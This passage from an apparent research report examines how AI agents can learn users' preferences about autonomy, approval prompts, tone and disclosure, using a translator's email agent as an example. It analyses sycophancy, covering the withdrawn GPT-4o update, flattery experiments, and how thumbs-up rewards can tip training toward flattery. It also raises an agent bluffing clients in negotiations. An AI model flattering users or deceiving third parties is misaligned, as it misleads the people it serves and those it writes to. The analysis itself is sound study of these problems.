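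The larger problem for setting an agent's autonomy is that Wu and colleagues left out answers that included "ask me next time". These made up about 55% of answers, since people chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7% on average. The system therefore learned to predict what people permit once they are ready to make a permanent rule, but not when they want to be asked, which is the main question for the translator. The agent could ask her whenever its confidence is low, but it may predict with high confidence that she would accept Friday, and she may still want to decide herself.

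The training answers may also contain mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that copied this behaviour perfectly would share data that people gave away only because they had misunderstood the task, and each case would count as a correct prediction in the study.

### The limit on learning from behaviour

All these methods have to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. They cannot do this from her behaviour alone, because any set of choices fits more than one combination of preferences and errors.

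As an extreme example, reversing all of someone's utilities in the formula for noisy choices and making β negative leaves every probability unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel out. The same records fit a translator who dislikes embarrassing messages and usually avoids them, and one who loves embarrassing messages but usually chooses against her own wishes. We reject the second explanation because of what we already believe about people, and no additional records of her choices could rule it out.

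More ordinary ambiguities are harder to dismiss. Suppose the translator insists on seeing every reply, and the agent is in fact wrong once in 100 replies. She may know this and expect a bad reply to cost her 500. Or she may expect a bad reply to cost her 50 but believe the agent is wrong once in ten replies. Her expected cost from letting the agent send a reply alone is 5 in both cases, so she would make the same choices. If she overestimates the error rate for every kind of reply by the same factor of ten, watching her for another year would not show which explanation is right.

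The agent should still treat these cases differently. With *L* = 500 the threshold is 0.998, so an agent that is right 99% of the time should keep asking. With *L* = 50 the threshold is 0.98, so the same agent should act without asking. An agent that learned only from her behaviour could therefore adopt settings based on her mistaken belief and keep them.

The simplest explanation of a user's choices is often that she wants exactly what she does. An agent that prefers this explanation leaves no room for mistakes, so it would treat every prompt she approved without reading and every default she never noticed as something she wanted.

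Additional assumptions about how people behave can help if someone has checked them. The calculation for defaults worked because it included a figure for how many people never open the settings, which a developer can estimate by assigning defaults at random. A developer can likewise use deliberately wrong drafts to estimate how often the translator approves without reading. But Jeon and colleagues note that an agent learning with a poor model of human behaviour may end up with a worse idea of what people want than a designer could have written down by hand.

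Questions can provide information that behaviour leaves out. The agent could ask the translator how many of its last 100 replies she thinks were wrong, then show her the record and offer the choice again. If she guessed ten and the record shows one, she may be happy to let it send routine replies. If she still wants to see them all, a mistaken belief about its accuracy probably isn't the reason, and the agent should keep asking for her approval. She may consider a bad reply very serious, or she may value having the final say for its own sake, and the agent would have to ask her to find out which.

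## Preferences about an agent's social behaviour

An agent that asks for approval at the right moments can still be tiresome to work with. The translator may find its tone too chummy, or wish it would tell her when her reply sounds rude. She may welcome an unprompted reminder about an unpaid invoice on Monday morning but resent it while she is translating a difficult paragraph. She may also care how the agent treats her clients, and whether it tells them they are dealing with software.

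### A questionnaire about agents people have met

Researchers who study virtual characters, chatbots and social robots have mostly used their own questionnaires. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81 studies from one conference series used 89 questionnaires between 2013 and 2018, and that 76% of these appeared in only one paper. Together, the studies measured 189 constructs, which are the qualities that questions are meant to capture, such as trust.

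More than 100 researchers helped to develop a common replacement. *The 19 Unifying Questionnaire Constructs of Artificial Social Agents* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2020) describes how 49 researchers sorted the constructs into broad categories and 23 then grouped similar ones. This produced 19 constructs covering more than 80% of the originals. The team wrote 131 statements for them. *The artificial-social-agent questionnaire* (2022) reports a validation study in which 532 crowd-workers used these statements to rate people's interactions with 14 agents. The researchers checked that ratings of statements about the same construct correlated (convergent validity) and that ratings of statements about different constructs did not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity).

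The final version, in *Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire Instrument* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2022), has 90 statements, each rated from −3 (disagree) to 3 (agree). The table groups the constructs by subject, with the number of statements in brackets.

| Subject | Constructs |
|---|---|
| What the agent is like | Believability (20), likeability (5), coherence (4), intentionality (4), sociability (3), personality (3), attentiveness (3), social presence (3) |
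| How useful it is | Usability (3), performance (3), trust (3) |
| How the user experiences it | Emotional experience (9), alliance with the agent (6), enjoyability (4), effect on the user's image (4), mutual influence (4), acceptance (3), engagement (3), attitude (3) |

A short version has 24 statements, one for each construct except believability, which has five parts, and emotional experience, which has two.

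The questionnaire measures how people experienced an agent, not what they want from one. The researchers' summary chart adds up all the scores, and agreeing that an agent "is emotionless" lowers the total. The translator might be happy with her email agent and still give it a low score. The three acceptance statements, such as "I will use [the agent] again in the future", come closest to measuring a preference, but she may keep using an agent she finds cold because it saves her an hour a day.

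The questionnaire has no statements about whether the agent should disagree with its user, offer suggestions unasked or tell other people that it is an AI. Statements about the user's image, such as "[The agent] makes me look good", are the closest it comes to covering third parties.

A developer could have the translator rate each statement twice, once for her current agent and once for the agent she would like. If she rates "a distinctive character" 2 for her current agent and −1 for her ideal one, she probably wants less personality. Her second rating is a stated preference about an agent she has never used, so the developer would be wise to let her try a plainer version for a week before changing anything permanently.

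### Tools and companions

People differ in whether they want an agent to be more like a tool or a companion. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2021), in *Utilitarian or Relational?*, studied this difference by describing two agents to 309 people who had used AI products. The "Getting-Things-Done Agent" used only essential data and aimed for efficiency. The "Companion Agent" interpreted many kinds of personal data and offered more personal support. Respondents rated each agent from 0 to 100, indicated which they preferred on a seven-point scale, and explained why.

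The researchers analysed the explanations of the 199 people with a clear preference, 130 for the first agent and 69 for the companion. They found three differences:

- People who preferred the tool wanted predictable suggestions, and some suspected that a creative suggestion was an advertisement. People who preferred the companion liked surprises, especially ones that taught them something about themselves.
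- The first group wanted the agent to know as little as possible about them. One found the companion unpleasant while accepting that both agents used the same data. The second group saw shared information as part of a closer relationship.
- The first group insisted on making the final decision. The second was more willing to delegate it.

The other 110 respondents, more than a third, had at most a slight preference. It is therefore better to treat tool and companion as two ends of a range than as two kinds of people, and we can't learn much from the study about the people in between.

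The third difference suggests that people who want a friendlier agent will also let it do more, but the scenarios combined friendliness with wider use of data and more ambitious suggestions, so respondents could not choose friendliness alone. The translator may want a chatty agent that sees only her inbox and sends nothing without her approval. The woman who deleted many of her AI companion's instructions, but kept the right to step in, also wanted both a relationship and control. A choice experiment that varied tone, data use and autonomy separately would show how many users are like them.

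Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which greetings, pronouns and politeness helped predict how socially a person approached an agent. These signs take no extra effort to collect, but they are easy to misread because some people say "please" to software out of habit.

### What a quick rating rewards

People who can't describe the tone they like can usually react to an example. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The logit model used in choice experiments can turn many such picks into a score for each answer. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is even quicker, because the person rates a single answer with one click.

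Both methods usually record how someone feels about an answer just after reading it. Suppose the translator shows her agent a sharp email to a client who hasn't paid, and asks whether it is fair. One answer praises her for being firm, while another points out that she sent the invoice to an old address. She may well prefer the first answer and discover that the address was wrong only when the client writes back, when nobody is asking her to rate the answer again.

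This matters more when a developer uses the ratings for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an invented example, the main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.8. If thumbs make up a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

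honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.5 + 0.3*w*

Training favours the honest answer when *w* is below about 0.43 and flattery when it is above that, even though neither signal has changed. A developer who raises *w* in small steps may see no problem until it passes this threshold.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something like this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively or flattered them. This included validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the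 previous version on Monday.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably amplified the shift. It presents this as an early assessment and reports no test of the thumbs signal alone, so the exact cause is uncertain.

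The account is stronger evidence of how a company can misread its users. A small number of users had tried the model in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product among real users, and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. All three can rise when people enjoy an answer that is bad for them, so agreement between them is not necessarily independent confirmation.

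OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to have volunteers try some models first. Volunteers could help if they report back after a few weeks, but asking only for their first impressions would repeat the original problem.

### Experiments with flattering AI

The best evidence on how flattery affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. (This is not the Cheng who led the trial at Apple.) The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged that all the writers were, but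 the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. The figures are the estimated effects of the flattering version, in points on seven-point scales.

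| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

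Participants also trusted the flattering source more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The letters are closer to real conduct than the ratings are, but the experiments did not measure whether participants later reconciled with the other person.

A half-point gain in rated quality is small and would be hard to detect from one person's clicks. But a company with millions of ratings can average out the differences between individuals and train its model on the preference that remains.

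The researchers compared approval only with disapproval, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in liking may therefore be a dislike of criticism, and the results do not show that people prefer flattery to ordinary tact. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because forum members had judged those conflicts, although these members may not share everyone's values.

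The final paper adds the experiment on the stated source and shows that tone is separate from agreement. Making a reply warm and human-like instead of neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Users who ask for a friendlier agent are therefore not necessarily asking for one that agrees with them, and making an agent less friendly probably does not remove the harm.

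### Unprompted help

A user's immediate reaction should be more informative about interruptions than about flattery, because an interruption disrupts her straight away, while the harm from flattery comes after she has rated the response. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested unrequested help with 65 students who wrote code in two 20-minute sessions. In one session, an assistant offered suggestions without being asked. In the other, the students used an ordinary chat assistant that waited for their questions.

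The standard version did not make suggestions while a student was typing. It offered up to three suggestions after five seconds of inactivity, provided at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or message. It also responded immediately when the student's code produced an error. A second version could also preview a suggested change in the code. A third, "persistent" version waited only five seconds between suggestions and offered up to five suggestions. Each student tried one of the three versions.

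| Version | Gain in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent assistant improved the work about as much as the one with previews but was far less popular. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying", which a measure of code quality alone would not have shown. They opened more of its suggestions than users of the standard version did (9.5 per task against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences were not statistically significant.

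The experiment doesn't show that timing alone caused the dislike, because the persistent version also gave more suggestions at a time and lacked some of the instructions that guided their content. Some of the improvement over ordinary chat may come from better information rather than the assistant's initiative, because the proactive assistants could read the student's code and the ordinary one couldn't. One student preferred the proactive assistant because it could read the code. A chat assistant that could read the code but spoke only when asked would have been a better comparison.

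Several students wanted to switch the suggestions off or change their frequency. The translator would probably want the same choice. A programmer who stops typing for five seconds may be stuck, but a translator may be looking for the right word.

### The people on the receiving end

When an agent writes to someone else, asking the user does not measure the recipient's preferences. The trials described earlier had no real recipients, and Cheng and colleagues did not ask the other people in their participants' conflicts how they felt about not getting an apology. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

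Disclosure is the clearest case where the two sides may disagree. The translator may want her agent's messages labelled so that clients forgive a stiff phrase, or she may prefer no label because clients hired her. Her clients may not care who confirms a meeting but feel deceived if software wrote the apology for a missed deadline. A single question about whether agents should identify themselves would hide these differences, so researchers should ask about specific kinds of message.

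There is some evidence that people think less of advice when it is labelled as AI-written. In one of the flattery experiments, participants read identical AI-written advice and were told that it came from either a person or an AI. Those who thought a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher and their trust in the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher. If clients react in the same way, a user who wants to make a good impression has a reason not to disclose the agent. This is a prediction by analogy, because the participants were reading advice, not letters from someone they did business with. They also knew the stated source from the start, and a client who finds out after six months of friendly emails may react much more strongly.

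Participants trusted advice less when the label led them to think an AI had written it, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much flattery affected their judgement. Telling clients that an agent is writing to them therefore does not make it acceptable for the agent to manipulate them.

In a negotiation, the translator might like her agent to tell a client that she is almost fully booked when her calendar is empty, because the client may then accept a higher fee. A survey of users could find strong support for such bluffing because it left out the clients who would be misled. To address this, researchers could ask half the respondents what their own agent may say in a negotiation and the other half what someone else's agent may say to them, using the same examples. If 60% of the first half would let their own agent bluff but only 15% of the second half would accept bluffing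 from someone else's, a developer should not treat the 60% as public approval.

Asking actual recipients would be better still. The translator's clients could say whether they want to know when the agent wrote a message, which messages they would rather receive from her, and how they would reach her if the agent misunderstood them. Researchers could also label a random half of the agent's messages and compare the replies. But the clients would first have to agree to take part, and would then suspect that any message might be the agent's, so researchers cannot easily observe how people react to an undisclosed agent without deceiving somebody.

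### How far to give users what they ask for

There is a good case for letting users decide how warm an agent is, because they have to live with it and their preferences differ. A translator may want a cheerful agent, while her colleague wants only the facts. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that a single default can't capture every preference among the 500 million weekly users it had at the time. In the flattery experiments, a warm tone did not detectably harm people's judgement.

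A user's preference for agreement also deserves some respect. Someone who has just lost a client may want sympathy that evening and an analysis next week. A user who has heard an objection and decided to go ahead can reasonably tell the agent not to repeat it. An agent that ignored this request would be treating a difference in taste or risk tolerance as a mistake.

But most people who receive flattery have not asked for it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that those who felt their adviser was objective were more strongly affected by its flattery. Participants liked the answers partly because they thought they were impartial, so their high ratings don't show that they knowingly wanted agreement. A researcher who wants to know whether people would choose flattery has to tell them which answers are flattering.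 The translator could see a supportive and a critical assessment of the same email, with an explanation of how each came about, and say which she would want next time. Her answer after a month of seeing both would be closer to her reflective preference.

When an agent can take actions, it should not always go along with a user's wish for agreement, even an informed one. If the translator asks for encouragement, the agent can praise what is good about her email and word its criticism kindly, but it should still mention that the invoice went to the wrong address. She can tell it to stop commenting on her tone, but she should not be able to make it tell her client that the invoice arrived.

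## When stated and revealed preferences disagree

A translator types "always ask before sending" into her agent's settings in the first week, then turns on auto-approve in the third. Her instruction and her behaviour now suggest different defaults, and a developer has to decide which to go by.

Some apparent conflicts aren't real. If she had kept the prompts and approved two hundred drafts unchanged, her behaviour would have been consistent with her request, because she had only asked to see the messages. People can also trust an agent and still want to check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify an AI's work or do without its help in 79.3% of the trials in which they gave it a high trust rating. Turning on auto-approve does create a real conflict, because the agent can't follow that setting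 and still ask her every time.

### Written instructions against past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an AI acting for someone learns more from their instructions or their past choices. American adults went online and chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions and could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI.

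Each person's bonus depended on one lottery, chosen by either the participant or the AI, so people had a reason to write clear instructions. The researchers excluded six people whose instructions contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267. Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to predict the new choices.

| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
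| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if those choices came from harder questions, or from questions designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. The advantage of the full 13 choices was statistically solid but small, less than half a question per person. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

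People were poor judges of which method suited them. Each had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them. Among those for whom the choice mattered, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Much of the problem seems to be how people write their instructions. Claude's instructions, which averaged 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's, did about as well as the choices. The choices also had a larger advantage among people who were inconsistent about risk, perhaps because these people's preferences are harder to put into words.

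Predictions based on past choices and predictions based on instructions disagreed on 25% of questions. Each question had only two options, so one of the predictions had to be right. Those based on choices were three percentage points more accurate overall, which means they were right in about 56% of the disagreements, and those based on instructions were right in about 44%. A developer should therefore not conclude that an agent can ignore instructions whenever they conflict with past choices.

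When Ellis and Huang gave AI models both a user's instructions and information about the user's revealed preferences, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of the cases where the two disagreed, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Whether an agent follows stated or revealed preferences may therefore depend on which company's model it runs on, even if nobody deliberately chose this.

Lotteries are also very different from autonomy settings. The participants could see every prize and its odds, nobody else bore the consequences, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. The translator's records come from busy days when she may not have read the drafts, and her mistakes reach her clients.

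The scoring also favours past choices. Suppose someone writes "take the higher average payment" but repeatedly picks the safer lottery out of nerves. The study counts her instruction as wrong every time, even if she would stand by it after comparing it with her choices. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when impulses or a wish to make a good impression cause their statements and choices to differ. A fairer test would show people the questions on which the two predictions disagreed and ask which answer they endorse, without saying where each answer came from.

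### What professionals said about their use of AI

The best-known comparison of statements with usage records takes the two from different people. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) used a version of Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. Of these, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation (working with the user) and 35% as automation (doing the task directly). In the company's records of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation.

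The company recruited the participants through crowdworking platforms, and they may have used other companies' AI for some tasks, whereas the records cover Claude's users. The disagreement between the two sources therefore doesn't establish that people exaggerate their own involvement.

The interviews also measure shares of people, while the records measure shares of tasks. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 65 have 10 conversations each, of which seven are collaborative. The other 35 have 20 each, of which five are collaborative. Then 65% of users mainly collaborate with AI, but only 630 of the 1,350 conversations, or 47%, are collaborative. The whole difference could therefore arise because heavy users automate more, even if everyone describes their own behaviour accurately.

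Anthropic's possible explanations include differences between the samples and inaccurate self-reports. It also says that people may revise Claude's work after the chat ends, which would make the work look more automated in the records than it is.

The interviews contain better evidence of a gap between what a person says they want and what the same person does. All 125 creative professionals mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, yet many acknowledged that AI sometimes drove the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". These admissions are still self-reports, but people have little reason to invent them.

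### The privacy paradox

The most familiar gap between stated and revealed preferences is the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but give their data away for little in return. Similarly, most users in Zou's survey were concerned about their conversations, but few had ever paid for better protection.

This is a paradox only if both answers concern the same thing. Someone can worry about what companies do with data in general and still think it reasonable to tell an airline her date of birth. Similarly, the translator can worry about agents writing to people and still let her own agent confirm Friday at ten.

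The comparison also assumes that people had a real opportunity to act on their concern. Zou's users put their highest price on avoiding human review, but *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* found that only 6 of the 30 AI products it audited let users opt out of it. Only 40% of the settings and actions it found had a documented default state, so users often could not tell what would happen if they did nothing. Leaving such a setting unchanged is therefore almost no evidence of how much a user cares about privacy.

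This criticism doesn't explain every case. Some people know about a control and could easily use it, but don't. Their stated concern is probably weaker than it sounds, but a researcher has to establish that they knew about the control and could easily have used it before drawing that conclusion.

### The same people, first asked and then observed

An ideal study would ask users how much autonomy they want an agent to have and then observe them using that agent for several weeks. No published study of a deployed agent seems to have done this. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) points out that much of the research on delegation records only stated preferences.

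The closest match is a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. They first answered eight questions about whether an assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act, with two questions each on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They then supervised an assistant through an invented day of 18 actions, including seven that the user had not requested, such as publicly announcing that she was travelling.

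Thirty-five of the participants also set a standing rule for each of the four categories before the day began. In 52 cases, a participant had answered "ask" to both questions in a category, and in 51 of these they also chose "ask" as the rule. Participants who had answered "automatically" twice or "never" twice were less consistent. In these 22 cases, they chose the matching rule only 11 times and chose "ask" 10 times.

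The assistant later showed these 35 people 56 prompts for the kind of unrequested action they had answered "never" to. They approved 24 of the prompts, and 17 people approved at least one.

This probably overstates how readily people abandon a firm "never", because anyone who had made it a rule did not see the prompt. The wording also changed. The early questions reminded people that they had not requested the action and asked whether the assistant should do it "on its own", while the prompts only described the action, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. Someone who does not want an assistant to buy extras on its own may still accept a sensible one when it asks. The instructions did define "never" as blocking the action without asking, but people may have answered the question as it was worded.

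Yan says that the study cannot show why people changed their decisions. Participants took about 11 minutes on average, so weeks of experience can't be the reason. The assistant spent no real money and deleted no real files, so participants risked little by approving.

Yan's distinction between a preference and a commitment applies here. People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which let them decide each case when it came up instead of in advance. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Likewise, the translator's rule "always ask before sending" specifies when the agent should stop, but not which messages she will want to send.

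### Five explanations for one change of setting

The translator's move to auto-approve has at least five possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What may have happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor wording | By "always" she meant anything delicate, and she had not thought about routine confirmations. | When she writes the rule, the agent shows her sample emails, and she says it need not ask about the routine ones. |
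| Changed mind | She has seen the agent handle her mail well and trusts it with more. | On a quiet day, the agent makes her choose again with nothing preselected, and she picks auto-approve. |
| Fatigue | She still wants a check but cannot face thirty prompts a day. | She turns the prompts back on when the agent offers to collect them into two lists a day. |
| Different tasks | A long job for one regular client has filled her inbox with harmless messages. | She treats each kind of message as before, and restores the prompts when the job ends. |
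| Lapse against her own judgement | She had a deadline and knew that she shouldn't switch off the check. | The next morning she calls it a mistake and reverses it. |

When a user's choices conflict with a rule she wrote weeks earlier, it is hard to tell whether she worded the rule poorly or changed her mind, because she may remember the rule as meaning whatever she wants now. The agent therefore needs to ask her about examples when she first writes the rule and keep her answers.

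Fatigue and a changed mind can both lead to quick approvals. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said familiarity or time pressure made them more likely to approve and move on, but one had also come to trust the tools more as they matured. Deliberately wrong drafts can help tell the two apart. If the translator catches them until the day she turns on auto-approve, she was still paying attention.

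Long reading times are weaker evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. Their success at finding faults varied between tasks, but their confidence barely did. The translator could therefore spend a minute on each draft, feel sure she is checking properly and still miss a wrong date.

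Fatigue can also cause a lapse, but the agent should handle the two differently. If she is tired of prompts, it should find a less tiresome way to check with her. If the problem was one bad evening, the old arrangement may still suit her the next day.

### The case for following her latest choice

The translator had never used the agent when she wrote her instruction. By week three, she knows how good its drafts are and how often it interrupts her. *Does choice change preferences?* cites research on preference discovery, in which people learn their own tastes only through experience. A developer who always gives priority to her first statement treats what she has learned since as backsliding.

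Turning on auto-approve is an instruction as well as behaviour for the developer to interpret, because the user went to the settings and changed them. It is also more recent than her stated preference.

But a choice can still be a poor guide to what is good for the person making it. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of someone's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five factors that make a difference between the two more likely, and all five could apply to auto-approve:

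- passive choice, if she accepted a box that the software had already ticked;
- complexity, if she did not understand that an email can contain hidden instructions to the agent;
- limited personal experience, because three weeks may not include a serious mistake;
- marketing, if a pop-up urged her to "work faster";
- a choice between present and future, because she saves time today and may lose a client in March.

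Some of the same doubts apply to her original instruction, since she had even less experience when she wrote it. A developer can use the list to judge how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, but neither automatically outweighs the other.

### When doing more of something makes people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company can misread its users' behaviour even if it only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

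Their mathematical model describes someone viewing a stream of posts or videos. After each item, the person's impulsive self may continue automatically. If it doesn't, their forward-looking self decides whether to continue. In an invented example, one viewer's forward-looking self wants four items on average. Each item is worth 2 to her while she still wants more and nothing afterwards, and takes time she values at 1. If *p* is the probability that her impulsive self continues after an item, she views an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items she does not want.

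| *p* | Average items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

A company that watches only her usage sees steady improvement until *p* passes 0.8. Her forward-looking self then decides that visiting is no longer worthwhile, and she quits. Better content could also raise her usage from four items to five, by giving her five she wants, but her net benefit would then be 5 rather than 3. The company can't distinguish the two cases by counting the items she views.

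The translator's approve button is like the bowl of chips, because clicking it again takes less thought than stopping to read. Her visit to the settings page was probably more deliberate. The model is therefore a good reason not to infer much from two hundred quick approvals, but a weaker reason to doubt that she meant to turn on auto-approve. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the real ones, so their model can't be used to prove that they are.

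Some harms build up so slowly that no single choice reflects them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training AI on immediate satisfaction may overlook cumulative effects such as fading skills. The translator may sensibly save time with each email she hands over, but after two years she may struggle to write a difficult one herself.

### Long-term aspirations

An agent could ask the translator what she is trying to achieve and use her answer to interpret her day-to-day choices. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, favour serving people's explicit long-term aspirations over their immediate desires, which people often regret. If the translator wants her clients to feel that they deal with her personally, the agent has a reason to keep showing her the messages that affect those relationships.

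Iyer and colleagues support their proposal with two studies of American users of generative AI. People mainly valued it for practical purposes such as completing tasks and learning. Those who felt better able to shape its output also reported greater gains in what they could do. That fits the proposal, but people who get good results may feel more in control as a result. The finding also does not show that serving people's aspirations leaves them better off.

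Thinking about a long-term goal can change what people choose. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) had people compare ordinary AI answers to personal questions with answers from a retrained model. They preferred the retrained model's answers 46% of the time without further guidance, and 53% of the time when asked to consider the goal of self-discovery. The preferred model changed, but the difference was only seven points, so most choices probably did not depend on the goal.

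The researchers also supplied that goal. Finishing work by five is a respectable long-term goal too, and it might have led people to the opposite choice. A developer can influence which setting the translator picks by deciding which goal to remind her of.

### When respect for reflection becomes paternalism

Suppose a user turns on auto-approve, but the agent keeps asking for approval because its developer believes that on reflection she would want the prompts. The developer is then overruling her for her own good, which is paternalistic. Commercial interests make this more worrying because they may bias the developer's judgement of what users would want on reflection. A company that profits from heavy use may conclude that its customers would want more automation, while one that fears lawsuits may conclude that they would want more prompts.

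In *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sugden (2022) objects to the idea of a hidden "true preference" that biases distort. He imagines a prizewinner who can take €100 or a 50–50 gamble between €250 and nothing. She might see both options as gains and take the gamble, or she might feel that she already has the €100 and refuse to risk it. Sugden argues that neither view of the prize is correct, so it is a mistake to ask which choice is true and which is biased.

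Auto-approve saves the translator an hour each day but removes a final check, and her preference may depend on which effect she has in mind. Under the rules of consistent choice, she can't have both settings at once, but the rules don't determine which one she should give up. If someone pointed out the contradiction, she could reasonably reply that she has no firm preference.

Sugden also reconstructs an alternative from an earlier paper on health policy. Officials who need a consistent measure of what people want can smooth out inconsistent answers, as long as they present the standards they apply as their own judgement. A developer can do the same with a default by saying, for example, "We ask before sending client mail because mistakes are hard to undo", which is a judgement that users can dispute. A developer who instead says "Our users really want to be asked" is claiming to have discovered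 what users want, which they probably haven't.

Even if this objection is right, an agent can still question some of a user's clicks. When she relaxes control over actions that are hard to undo, one clear question ("From now on I'll send replies to clients without showing you. Is that what you want?") takes her a few seconds to answer and could prevent a serious mistake. If she says yes, the agent should do as she asks and not repeat the question every morning, which would wear her down.

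She may also want protection from her own lapses. If she wrote in week one, "don't let me switch this off when I'm on a deadline", a one-day delay would follow her instruction rather than the developer's theory about her. Her clients' interests can also justify limits, but the developer should then say that it is protecting the clients rather than claim to know what she really wants.

### Asking again after use

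Beshears and colleagues list several ways to learn about normative preferences without simply equating them with behaviour, including making people decide actively, observing what they choose after long experience, and studying the choices of well-informed people. An agent can combine all three by explaining the options after a month of use and having the user pick one, with nothing preselected.

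Users will give stricter answers than usual an hour after an embarrassing email, and more permissive ones during a rush. The best time to ask is an ordinary week, and asking again a month later would show whether the first answer was stable.

A developer can also measure how much a question's wording affects the answers. Suppose a random half of users see "Should the agent stop asking before it sends?" and 70% say yes, so 30% would keep the prompts. The other half see "Do you want to keep checking messages before they go out?" and 60% say yes. At least 30% of users would then express a different preference depending on the wording, so the developer should not describe either result as what users want.

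### Showing people their own records

People find it hard to turn their own choices into a rule. The participants in the lottery experiment could see all their past choices while writing instructions, but Claude wrote more informative ones from the same choices. The agent could therefore draft the rule and let the user correct it. For the translator, it might write: "You approved all 61 confirmations to regular clients, and rewrote 9 of 11 replies to complaints. Shall I send the confirmations myself and keep asking about complaints?"

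Yan similarly suggests that repeated approvals for one recipient become a rule for that recipient once the user confirms it. This would also correct an instruction that was too broad from the start.

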